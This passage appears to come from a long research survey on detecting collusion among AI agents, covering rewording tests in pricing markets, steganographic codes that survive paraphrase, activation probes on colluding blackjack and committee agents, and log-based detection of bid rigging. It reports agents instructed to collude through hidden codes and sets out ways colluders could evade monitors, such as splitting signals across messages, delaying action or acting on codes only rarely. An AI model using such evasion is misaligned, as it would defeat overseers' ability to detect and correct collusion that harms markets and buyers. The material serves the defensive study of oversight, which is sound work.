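- a joint reward and a code, in which the partner's instructions said which version of the wording meant "hold your price" and which meant "lower it";
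- a code and a stated intention, which agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others.

The script varied the wording in the same random way whether or not the partner knew the code. The speaker's messages therefore had the same distribution in the joint-reward markets with and without the code, so a monitor that read only those messages could not do better than chance at telling the two kinds of market apart. An overseer who guessed the right feature of the wording could still have found the code by comparing that feature with the partner's prices.

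Denamganaï tested 40 of the partner's 90 suitable turns in each condition. The condition that combined the code with a stated intention had 40 tests for the hours in which the two agreed and 40 for the hours in which they did not. Replies fell into four categories, because a seller could also withdraw its ask.

### A large gap with the code

| Condition | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
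| Joint reward | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, statement agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, statement disagrees | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

Rewording made a large difference to the partner when it knew the code. In the three conditions without a code, the gap between the partner and the outsider was near zero. In the first analysis of the code condition, the average distance was 0.615 for the partner and zero for the outsider. That outsider did not know the partner's previous price, which might have affected its choices. When Denamganaï repeated the test with an outsider that knew the price, the gap fell only slightly, to the 0.59 in the table.

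When the speaker's plain words contradicted the code, the partner's recorded prices followed the code in only 25 of 44 hours, compared with 34 of 46 when the two agreed. The test's gap was about as large in both cases, because it measures whether the wording affects the partner, not whether the partner always obeys. This avoids the dispute in the Fantoni and Nunes case over leads that did not fit the alleged code, which the arbitrators expected every lead to follow.

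A gap of zero would mean little if the outsider ignored messages altogether. So Denamganaï also gave the outsider other remarks that the script could have produced, and measured how far its reply to the real message differed from its average reply. When the speaker stated an intention, the distance was 0.05, with an interval that only just excluded zero. The distance was 0.14 when Denamganaï classified prices relative to the outsider's own usual price. The messages therefore affected the outsider's replies, but not by much. The outsider may have understood the messages but discounted them because they came from a competitor.

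Other checks support the main result. The partner's recorded action was the most common reply in 84 per cent of replayed turns in the earlier markets and 92 per cent in the later ones. A model judged that 231 of 240 rewordings kept the original meaning. However, the same model had written the rewordings, and in a preliminary check it recognised only 13 of 16 pairs of remarks that did mean the same thing.

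The experiment shows that the test can detect a planted code, but not how often it would flag an honest pair. Each gap is an average over ten markets, with only about four tested turns in each. To judge one pair, an overseer would need to know how much results vary among many individual honest pairs, for the same reason EDGAR needs a precise false positive rate.

### What the message monitor found

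Denamganaï also asked another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, whether each market contained collusion. When it read only the speaker's messages, it answered no in all 50 markets, including the ten in which the speaker had no code and stated its intention. A single seller saying it is sticking with its price does not sound like an agreement.

When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged 35 of the 40 markets with a colluding pair and 9 of the 10 without one. Flags were slightly more common in the markets without a pair, so they didn't help the overseer detect collusion. The monitor never named the two colluding sellers.

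Some of those nine flags may have been correct. The sellers without a script talked openly about price floors, though nobody had told them to collude, and a competition authority might well have wanted to see those conversations. Agrawal and colleagues had already seen sellers start coordinating once they could exchange messages. The label "no collusion" therefore means only that Denamganaï had not planted a colluding pair. A fairer test of the monitor would include markets in which the sellers don't discuss prices.

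Neither method detected the joint reward. The behavioural test gave a gap near zero because the partner had no reason to react to the exact wording. The monitor that read every seller flagged all ten of these markets, but it also flagged nearly all the markets without a colluding pair.

### Decoding a message and acting on it

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, also compare an agent that knows a code with one that doesn't. They call the first the Receiver and the second the Sentinel. An auditor chooses a question with a known answer and measures how much the message improves each agent's performance on it. The steganographic gap is

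(Receiver's score with the message − its score without) − (Sentinel's score with the message − its score without).

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to keep track of coin flips while using codewords for heads and tails. Each model wrote its reasoning for its own use, so it was both sender and Receiver. Seeing this reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points, and raised the accuracy of a Sentinel that had learned only some of the codewords by 37 points. The 15-point gap was 29 per cent of the Receiver's gain. For a Sentinel that had learned none of the codewords, the gap was 92 per cent of the Receiver's gain.

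The steganographic gap measures what an agent can decode when asked, while Denamganaï's test measures what the agent does in its own task. Suppose a seller understands a rival's code but ignores it and sets its price honestly. The steganographic gap could be large, because the seller could answer questions about the hidden instruction, but the partner-outsider gap would be near zero. The partner-outsider gap is better evidence on whether the seller took part, though the steganographic gap may still show that the rival tried to involve it.

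The steganographic gap also depends on the auditor's question. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the auditor asked for the answer to the problem, and large when the auditor asked whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor who asked only about the mathematics would have missed the hidden remark. Denamganaï's test doesn't require the auditor to choose a question, because it uses the price that the partner had to set anyway.

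A Sentinel may also do badly for reasons unrelated to a code. In another experiment, one set of texts had an unfamiliar style, and the Sentinel's accuracy fell to 48 per cent. When Anwar and colleagues told it to rewrite each text in its own style before answering, its accuracy rose to 65 per cent, so the style had caused a third of the apparent gap.

### Codes that survive rewording

An overseer can also defend against hidden signals by paraphrasing every message before it reaches the recipient. This should destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but it cannot reliably remove one carried by the message's meaning.

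Anwar and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. The right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary did not mention. They trained models to convey the nationality with six codes. Two of the codes used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used meaning. One of the codes based on meaning presented the same education and job as either a strength or a weakness. A trained decoder made the right decision every time from the original summaries.

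After a mild paraphrase, the decoder was still right at least 84 per cent of the time for five of the six codes. A more aggressive paraphrase disrupted all four codes based on formatting, wording or grammar, but accuracy for the two based on meaning remained at 95 and 100 per cent. The aggressive paraphrase also damaged 16 per cent of the summaries the researchers checked, for example by turning a year's expenses into a month's. A business would probably not accept that many errors in its agents' messages.

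The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, including the last two, which are carried by meaning. Denamganaï's test would miss those two, because rewording the message would not change the information the partner gets from it. An overseer could change the meaning instead, but honest agents would also react to that. Even if the partner reacted more than the outsider, it might be because the partner trusts the speaker more.

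Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) prove in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that a message can carry no more hidden information through an ideal paraphrase than the choice of what to say allows. If an agent can choose among eight equally suitable remarks, its choice could carry up to three bits, enough to distinguish eight instructions. One bit is enough to tell a partner whether to hold or lower its price. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that reducing how much agents can communicate may not reduce the harm much, because they can use their remaining capacity to share the most valuable fact.

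Denamganaï knew which feature carried the code and could check that the rewording had changed it. A real overseer looking for an unknown code could not check this, so a gap near zero could mean either that there was no code or that the rewording had left it intact. Trying several very different paraphrases that keep the meaning would help.

### A convention the outsider shares

Agents do not always have to arrange a code in advance. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models coordinate reliably without messages by choosing whatever option stands out, often as well as people or better. In Motwani and colleagues' older experiments, two copies of GPT-4 picked the same integer about half the time without communicating. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. If those weights lead the copies to read a certain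 phrase the same way, that shared reading could serve as a code.

Denamganaï's outsider is a copy of the partner's model, so it would share the convention. If rewording changed each listener's actions by a distance of 0.6, the gap would be zero, so the overseer should look at the two distances as well as the gap. A large reaction from both would show that the wording affects this model in a way its plain meaning does not explain, though it would not prove collusion.

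Denamganaï proposes two comparisons but has not yet run either. The first adds an outsider from another company's model. If the gap grew with this outsider, the convention would probably be in the weights the pair shares. An experiment by Anwar and colleagues gives this idea some support. They trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, and ordinary GPT-4.1 models recovered more of the hidden content than GPT-5 models did. But a different model may also react differently to innocent changes in wording, so the overseer would first have to compare the two models on honest messages. The second comparison gives an outsider a summary of the pair's past exchanges. If the gap then disappeared, the pair had probably built the convention from that history.

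An overseer could have found the code in this experiment without the test. It was written in the partner's private instructions, which are among the prompts needed to run the test, and the partner mentioned it in its notes on all 40 turns sampled in the first analysis. The test would be more useful if two agents had developed a convention that their notes did not explain clearly, but Denamganaï did not test such a case.

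### Colluders who expect the test

Denamganaï assumes that the colluders do not know about the test. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents could authenticate their messages, which means checking that a message came from their partner. An overseer could then no longer pose as one of them, and Denamganaï accepts that this would defeat the test.

That seems too pessimistic about rewording. An agent that rejects an altered message still has to choose a price, and without the hidden instruction it cannot know which price would match its reply to the original. Suppose the hidden instruction is "hold" half the time and "lower" the other half, and the partner picks one at random whenever authentication fails. The average distance between its replies to the original and altered messages would still be 0.5. Authentication is a better defence against an overseer who plants a false instruction and checks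 whether the partner obeys it.

Colluders could evade the test more easily by spreading an instruction over several messages, since Denamganaï rewords only the latest one. They could also act on the instruction many hours later, when the overseer is no longer looking for an effect, or use the code less often. If the partner followed the code on only one tested turn in ten, a gap of 0.59 would shrink to about 0.06. That is within the interval for the joint-reward markets, which had no code. The overseer would then need far more data, as investigators do when bridge players cheat on only a few deals.

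### Prompts and pairs

For this test, the overseer needs the partner's complete prompts and access to the same model. The host of a marketplace usually has neither, so the companies running the agents would have to do the test themselves or give an auditor access. They must also keep replayed decisions separate from the real market, so that a test does not place a real order. Running the same model through different suppliers can also cast doubt on the results. Denamganaï ran the later markets and replays through two suppliers and found no difference between them, but had only enough data to rule out a large difference.

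Denamganaï also knew which two sellers to test. In a market with 100 sellers, there are 9,900 possible pairs of sender and recipient. A test of 40 turns takes 1,200 replies, even without the extra check on whether the outsider is listening, so testing every pair would take almost 12 million. An overseer could start with 100 tests, each rewording all the messages one agent receives, and look for the sender only if that agent reacted strongly. This might miss a weak effect among many messages, and nobody has tried it in this market. The overseer could also start with agents whose prices or connections already looked suspicious, as a poker room does.

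## Blackjack teams of language models: looking inside the agents

A company that runs a language model can record both the model's messages and the numbers the model computes while writing them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to look for groups of colluding agents. In one test, two agents at a simulated blackjack table take the roles of spotter and big player, as in real card-counting teams.

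### The table

Four agents chat and place bets while playing eight hands from one shoe. In the collusion version, the software gives one of them, the Counter, a rough count before each hand. The Counter must pass the count through ordinary table talk to another agent, the Big Player, who bets accordingly. Before each shoe, the two agree on a new code in a private conversation, and they are instructed to keep the chat natural. The other two players are not told about the scheme. A separate model acts as pit boss and reads the public chat for signs of cheating.

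Rose and colleagues ran 20 shoes with a team and 20 with four honest players. To see whether the signalling worked, they measured the correlation between each player's bets and the count. A correlation of +1 means the bets rise exactly in line with the count, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The Big Players averaged +0.42 and everyone else was close to zero. Eleven of the 20 Big Players were above +0.5, but one was at −0.88 and so tended to bet most when the cards were worst. The researchers kept the failed attempts because the pairs were still trying to use their codes.

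### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, through a series of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-32B, one of the four models in the study, has 64 layers, each with 5,120 activations per token. The activations at the end of a message depend on all the text up to that point, including the model's private instructions.

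An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Rose and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each agent's public message, from five layers near the middle of the model. They rescaled each number to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is the weighted sum

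s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d,

where the z's are its rescaled activations, the w's are the weights and d is how many numbers there are. A high score means that the agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training examples.

These examples came from 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and the military. Four agents discuss a case for three rounds and then vote between two options. In the collusion version, two of them have a private channel and secret instructions to steer the committee towards the worse option. In the honest version, agents with the same four names discuss the same case without the secret instructions. Some honest agents had orders to argue aggressively, so that the probe could not detect collusion from forceful language alone.

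The researchers discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the colluders did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordinating. The remaining 36 runs supplied 72 colluders and 72 honest agents for training.

### From one agent to the group

The overseer wants to know whether anyone at the table is colluding, without knowing whom to suspect. Suppose the four players score 2.1, 0.3, 1.7 and −0.1. Rose and colleagues tested five ways to combine the evidence:

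- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, here 2.1.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. This is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.
- The Asymmetry Probe gives a second classifier four facts about the scores: their mean (1.0), range (2.2), variance (0.85) and Deception Split (1.8).
- Sorted Concatenation goes back to the full activations. It joins the four agents' lists in order of their scores, compresses the result to 50 numbers and gives these to a classifier.
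- Activation Alignment ignores the scores. It measures how closely the activations of each pair of agents point in the same direction, and averages this over the six pairs.

If the scores were 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 instead, Peak Suspicion would still be 2.1, but Deception Split would fall to 0.2. Deception Split is therefore unaffected by anything in a scenario that raises every agent's score equally, so it would miss collusion among all four players.

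Deception Split is also related to the likelihood ratio from the bridge cases. Assume that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that collusion raises the scores of exactly two agents by the same amount. A split of S then corresponds to a generalised likelihood ratio of

e^(S² / 2σ²).

With σ at 0.5, a split of 1.8 gives a ratio of about 650. This exaggerates the evidence, because the formula uses the pair and the increase that best fit the scores. Four honest players also have a top two, and luck alone would give them an average split of about 0.66, for a ratio of 2.4. The overseer should therefore set the alarm threshold from honest games.

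The best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects their activations. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

To test the probes on familiar material, the researchers trained them on 16 of the 17 committee fields and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each field. For unfamiliar material, they trained the probes on all the committees and tested them on blackjack and six other tasks: reviewing code, recommending stocks, releasing software, editing a knowledge base, writing a research report and covering a news story. Each of these six tasks had six scenarios, with one collusion run and one honest run per scenario.

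The results are in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On committees, four of the methods scored 1.00 on every model, and Activation Alignment scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Each cell in the table below gives the average for the six other tasks, followed by the score for blackjack.

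| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
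| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

GPT-OSS-20B's figures for the six tasks cover only three of them, because it produced no usable collusion runs on the others.

On blackjack, the best method for each model reached at least 0.99, but the best method varied between models. Activation Alignment was nearly perfect on GPT-OSS-20B but the worst of the five methods on DeepSeek-R1, so an overseer who had to choose a method in advance could easily have chosen badly.

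A monitor can also have a high AUROC but be of little practical use. On Llama-3.1-70B, with false positives held to 1 per cent, the best method caught only 38 per cent of collusion runs on the six other tasks. Activation Alignment caught all the blackjack teams at that setting, but the test included only 20 honest games. A method that wrongly flags one honest game in eight would still have about a 7 per cent chance of flagging none of the 20.

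Collusion in the six tasks was harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight Qwen3-32B agents, the best AUROC on those tasks was 0.64, compared with 0.88 for two among four. The AUROC for blackjack stayed close to 1.

### What the chat and the bets revealed

Text monitors did badly on blackjack unless they had examples of similar signalling. Qwen3-32B, acting as pit boss, flagged one of the 20 teams and no honest games. Gemma-4 31B flagged all 20 teams, but also 19 of the 20 honest games. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, flagged everything until the researchers explained the threat to it. It then caught 19 teams and wrongly flagged nine honest games.

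When Claude also saw sample transcripts of card-counting teams using other codes, it identified all 40 games correctly. The chat therefore contained enough information to expose the teams, so these codes were not perfectly secure. But the probes had trained only on committees, so Rose and colleagues consider it fairer to compare them with Claude when it was given committee examples instead. In that test, Claude caught 11 of the 20 teams with no false positives.

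The overseer could also recount the shoe and compare the count with each player's bets, as casinos do. One shoe is too short for this. Over eight hands, an honest player's bets would show a correlation with the count above +0.5 by luck about one time in ten, so more than a third of honest tables would have at least one such player. But an average correlation of +0.42 for the same player over 20 shoes would be more than four standard errors above zero. This check needs no access to the models, but it finds only teams whose signals affect the betting.

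### Collusion, or the instruction to collude?

Every colluder in the benchmark had secret instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them.

To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the names, wording and options between scenarios, and gave all four agents in a committee the same final request. They also trained a "null" probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents. It did no better than chance, which makes a general fault in the data an unlikely explanation. This result does not rule out the colluders' instructions as the explanation, because they were still in the colluders' context when the researchers recorded the activations, and neither half of the honest agents had them.

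An even simpler explanation for Activation Alignment's blackjack scores may be that the players' instructions differ. In an honest game, all four players have the same kind of instructions, while in a collusion game two of them have a different kind. This alone could make the players' activations less alike. Giving two honest players a harmless private task would test this, but the benchmark has no such game.

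Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added the missing controls to the committee scenarios, using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. In one control, agents received the same secret instructions as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to take part. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). It was little better at distinguishing colluders from agents who had a private channel and instructions to coordinate honestly (0.60).

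Including refusers among the honest training examples raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the probe was relying mostly on the instructions and private messages. When Mohsin and Rahman removed both from the context and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the fall may have occurred because removing text gives the probe inputs unlike those it trained on. On two other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

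The same probe flagged 59 per cent of the runs in which colluders had instructions but never acted on them, and 90 per cent of those in which they acted.

Timing can make collusion look easier to detect too. Rose and colleagues kept only committee runs in which both colluders voted for their target. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that flagged any run with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. It is unclear when Rose and colleagues recorded the committee activations, because one appendix takes them from the discussion and another from the final vote.

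Probes can detect more than an agent's instructions. In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and left them free to join the scheme or refuse. A probe trained on these choices separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in new scenarios. But when they used it to look for colluders before the vote, it caught at most 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false positive rate. It erred most often on honest agents who coordinated in private.

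The researchers also trained some agents on colluders' replies until the agents pushed for the worse option without being told to. The instruction-based probe separated these agents almost perfectly from agents trained on honest replies (0.995). But at the threshold the researchers had set earlier, it also flagged 21 per cent of the groups with agents trained on honest replies. The probe may have detected something else the agents picked up from the colluders' replies, such as their style, rather than the goal.

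Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. An operator can usually find a written instruction to collude by reading the prompts, so a probe would be more useful if the goal came from training. The evidence for that case is still narrow.

### Colluders nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues also tested their methods on agents that had not been told to collude. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a fault kept them from sharing enough of it to check properly, and some approved it anyway. The researchers classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods performed at chance. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any stated reasoning about collusion. The agents may just have been careless, in which case there was no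 collusion to detect.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published runs from Xinrui Shi and colleagues, who designed this task. The probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because the agents in those runs discussed the collusion openly.

Research on single agents that lie shows a similar gap. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper, reports that a detector caught instructed lies almost perfectly but barely caught spontaneous ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous lies worked very well on instructed lies, but probes trained on instructed lies were less reliable on spontaneous ones. If the same is true of collusion, examples of uninstructed collusion would be more valuable as training data than instructed examples, but they are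 much harder to collect.

### New models

Each model represents text differently, so a probe built for one model will not generally work on another. The overseer can reuse the training transcripts but must run them through the new model and fit the probe's weights again.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models of widely varying size and found that, when a prompt told a model to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They then trained models to hide a particular behaviour and deny it. A detector's score here is the average of its detection rate and the rate at which it correctly clears honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. On the trained models, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an established type of probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new one.

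More training data and more complex probes appear to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five models, the AUROC for recognising false denials was between 0.90 and 0.997. But asking the model whether it had been truthful, and measuring how strongly it leaned towards yes or no, gave about the same median result.

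Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents with secret instructions to sabotage a task. On Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than any in the blackjack study, the best probes beat monitors that read only the agent's actions. The researchers' honest examples included steps that an agent took after receiving the instructions but before starting the sabotage. A probe that detected only the instructions would have wrongly flagged those steps. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that probes can identify a colluding group, because each agent acted alone.

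### Tells and activations

A poker player watching an opponent's hands and an overseer using a probe are both looking for signs that the other party did not mean to give. Anyone at the table can look for a tell, but it is hard to learn what one means, because the observer sees few examples with known answers and one player's nervous habit may mean nothing in another. An overseer needs access to a model's internals to use a probe, but can train it on thousands of labelled examples run through one copy of the model and then use it on another copy.

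Both kinds of evidence can also point to the wrong cause. An honest player may look nervous because a cheat has just invited them to join a team. Similarly, an agent that refuses to collude can have activations like a colluder's.

People who know about tells try to hide them, and agents that are warned can partly do the same. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, it caught 71 per cent of collusion attempts, down from 87 per cent. It caught 55 per cent when the colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not train the agents to beat the monitor, which would be a harder test.

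A poker player can keep their hands still without playing any worse, but an agent may not be able to suppress these traces without colluding less successfully. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the pattern that their probe measured in the colluders' activations, successful collusion fell from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random pattern did not reduce it. The colluders therefore seem to have made some use of the pattern, although most of their success did not depend on it.

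### Agents from different companies

All five combination methods need activations from every agent in the group. A company can get these if it runs all the agents itself on open models. If it rents a closed model, only the provider can run the probe, as Rose and colleagues point out.

On a marketplace where each company brings its own agent, each provider could run a probe on its own agent and send the host only the score. The host could then use Peak Suspicion or Deception Split if every provider put its scores on a common scale, for example by measuring how far each score was above the average for honest messages. The host would also have to trust providers to report scores that might incriminate their own customers. Activation Alignment would not work between different models even if the providers shared everything, because the same position in two models' lists of numbers may not mean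 the same thing.

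## Procurement agents: searching logs for colluders who adapt

A company that buys from AI agents usually cannot replay their decisions or read their activations, because the agents belong to its suppliers, so it has only its own platform's logs. Ghanem (2026) designs a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. Steganalysis means looking for statistical traces of a hidden message without decoding it. The paper also gives a mathematical limit on what any such detector can find, but Ghanem has not yet measured how well this one works.

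### Bids from rival suppliers

In Ghanem's main example, competing suppliers' agents submit sealed bids on a procurement platform over many rounds. Some secretly agree on who will win each round and at what price. The chosen winner can charge more than the competitive price because the others bid even higher, yet each bid looks reasonable on its own.

The agents need only three bits to name the next winner among eight suppliers, and they could convey those bits through the wording of a bid, its timing or the order of their database queries.

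The overseer sees the agents' messages, their tool calls (including the bids) and the time of each. It may see these for only some of the agents. The detector looks for five kinds of evidence:

- a link between what an agent writes or does and a later result, such as who wins, across many runs;
- a change in that link when the detector shuffles the agents' names;
- words and phrases that are unusual for the context;
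- patterns in the timing of messages and actions;
- patterns in the order and content of tool calls.

Suppose a measure of the link between agents and results is 14 in the real record. Across many random shuffles of the agents' names, the measure averages 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The real record is then three standard deviations above the shuffled average.

This assumes that honest suppliers are interchangeable, which they rarely are. A supplier with lower production costs wins more often, and shuffling the names destroys that pattern too. Similarly, an honest agent's message can predict the result without any collusion, for example if the agent writes that its factory is full, then bids high and loses.

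### When two agents' bids move together

Ghanem's main measure of a link is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, had already applied it to the actions of pairs of players. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that it also worked in poker. For actions X and Y, the mutual information in bits is

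I(X; Y) = the sum, over every pair of actions, of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The measure is zero if the two players' actions are independent. This method suits rock-paper-scissors well because good players choose at random, so two honest players' choices should be unrelated. Suppliers, however, respond to the same news, so their actions can be related even when they are not colluding.

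Suppose suppliers A and B each bid high or low on 200 contracts. Steel is expensive for half of the contracts and cheap for the other half. Each supplier decides alone, and bids high 90 per cent of the time when steel is expensive and 10 per cent of the time when it is cheap.

| | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel expensive | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Steel cheap | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
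| All contracts | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Each supplier bids high on half of the 200 contracts. If they bid independently, both would bid high on about 50, but both do so on 82. The mutual information between their bids is 0.32 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, which could be mistaken for strong coordination. The price of steel explains the whole link, because the mutual information is zero when the overseer calculates it separately for expensive and cheap steel.

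Mutual information can also miss real collusion. If A and B agree always to bid high, their bids never vary, so you learn nothing new about one bid by knowing the other, and their mutual information is zero.

An overseer can allow for the price of steel because it is public, but other common causes may be hidden. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) studies the similar problem of whether AI models give the same answers more often than they should. It proves that for any pattern of agreement in right and wrong answers, there is a possible hidden factor that, if known, would make the models' answers independent. The same reasoning applies to high and low bids. An accused supplier could therefore always suggest a common cause that would explain the evidence, just as an accuser can always devise a code that fits it. Both should have to state their explanation in advance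 and test it on fresh data.

Jo and colleagues compared 72 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement between the models disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed to resemble one another, because their shared mistakes made the questions look hard. The resemblance reappeared as they added other companies' models. An overseer who learns what a normal bid is from a market full of similar agents could make the same error.

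### Copies of one model

Two strangers in a card room rarely make the same odd choice repeatedly, but agents from rival companies may do so because they run on the same model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports that groups of models from one family matched one another's choices substantially more often than mixed groups did, because answers within a family varied less.

But copies do not always match. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a small game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, but the players have not agreed what the light means. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees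 a total of 5.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so two copies of it succeeded together, but it often failed with other models. In one game, GPT-5.2 treated a dog as the light's natural meaning.

GPT-5.2 had no reliable convention of its own. As Alice, it removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

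The overseer therefore needs to measure how similarly copies of a given model bid in a given task. It could give the same public information to copies that have never been in contact and calculate the mutual information between their bids. If the suspects' bids are much more closely linked than this baseline, shared weights are a less likely explanation. The test requires knowing which model each supplier uses, and it doesn't account for any private instructions that make honest suppliers bid alike.

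Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes, but this is hard to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the forecast minus the result, and the result is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias about the events. This makes the high correlations weak evidence that the models make forecasts in similar ways.

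### Setting the alarm

Ghanem's detector combines the five kinds of evidence into one score, using logistic regression or a set of decision trees trained on runs with and without collusion. The training and test runs use different codes, so the detector cannot succeed just by recognising a code from training.

The overseer sets the alarm threshold by scoring a separate set of honest runs. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent requires a threshold above 99.9 per cent of honest scores, and the standard method needs at least 999 honest runs to guarantee that rate. Even then, a platform that checks 1,000 honest auctions a day can expect about one false alarm daily.

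The guarantee holds only if the honest runs resemble the auctions being monitored. In an experiment, the researcher knows which agents have no instructions to collude, but a real platform has only past auctions, some of which may have included colluders. The colluders' high scores would raise the threshold and make similar collusion harder to detect.

Honest behaviour also changes. In bridge, other players' choices on the same deals show what is normal, and in blackjack the cards determine the odds, but an AI agent's normal behaviour can depend on small details of its task. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, GPT models removed the wall more often when the signal was a red or blue light instead of a light turned on or off, though the payoffs were the same. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. If many suppliers use one model, an update could change all their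 bids at once, and the overseer would have to collect new honest runs before trusting the threshold again.

### Colluders who learn from the detector

Ghanem wants to test the detector against colluders who keep changing their code. After each round, a program tries variations on the code and keeps the one the detector scores as least suspicious, as long as it still carries enough information. The colluders know how the detector works but have not seen the honest runs used to set its threshold. Ghanem proposes reporting how detection changes from round to round, because a single score against a fixed code would make the platform look safer than it is.

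The plan covers three tasks: procurement, peer review of grant applications, and code review. Agents would work in groups of 4, 8 or 16, with up to half of each group colluding, and the overseer would see all, half or a quarter of the logs. Ghanem would compare the detector with several others, including a language model that reads the transcripts and a detector that uses only mutual information. The plan also includes activation probes like those in the blackjack study, but only to show how much an overseer loses by not seeing inside the models.

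Ghanem labels all the results in the paper's tables as illustrative placeholders. In these tables, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector catches 95 per cent of collusion with a fixed code, 29 per cent after eight rounds of adaptation, and 5 per cent with unrestricted tools. These numbers are Ghanem's expectations and should not be cited as the detector's performance.

The mathematical limit does not depend on them. It resembles the one Denamganaï gives for a message monitor, but it covers the whole log and allows for the false positive rate, α. If ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding agents' logs, then for any detector

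detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2).

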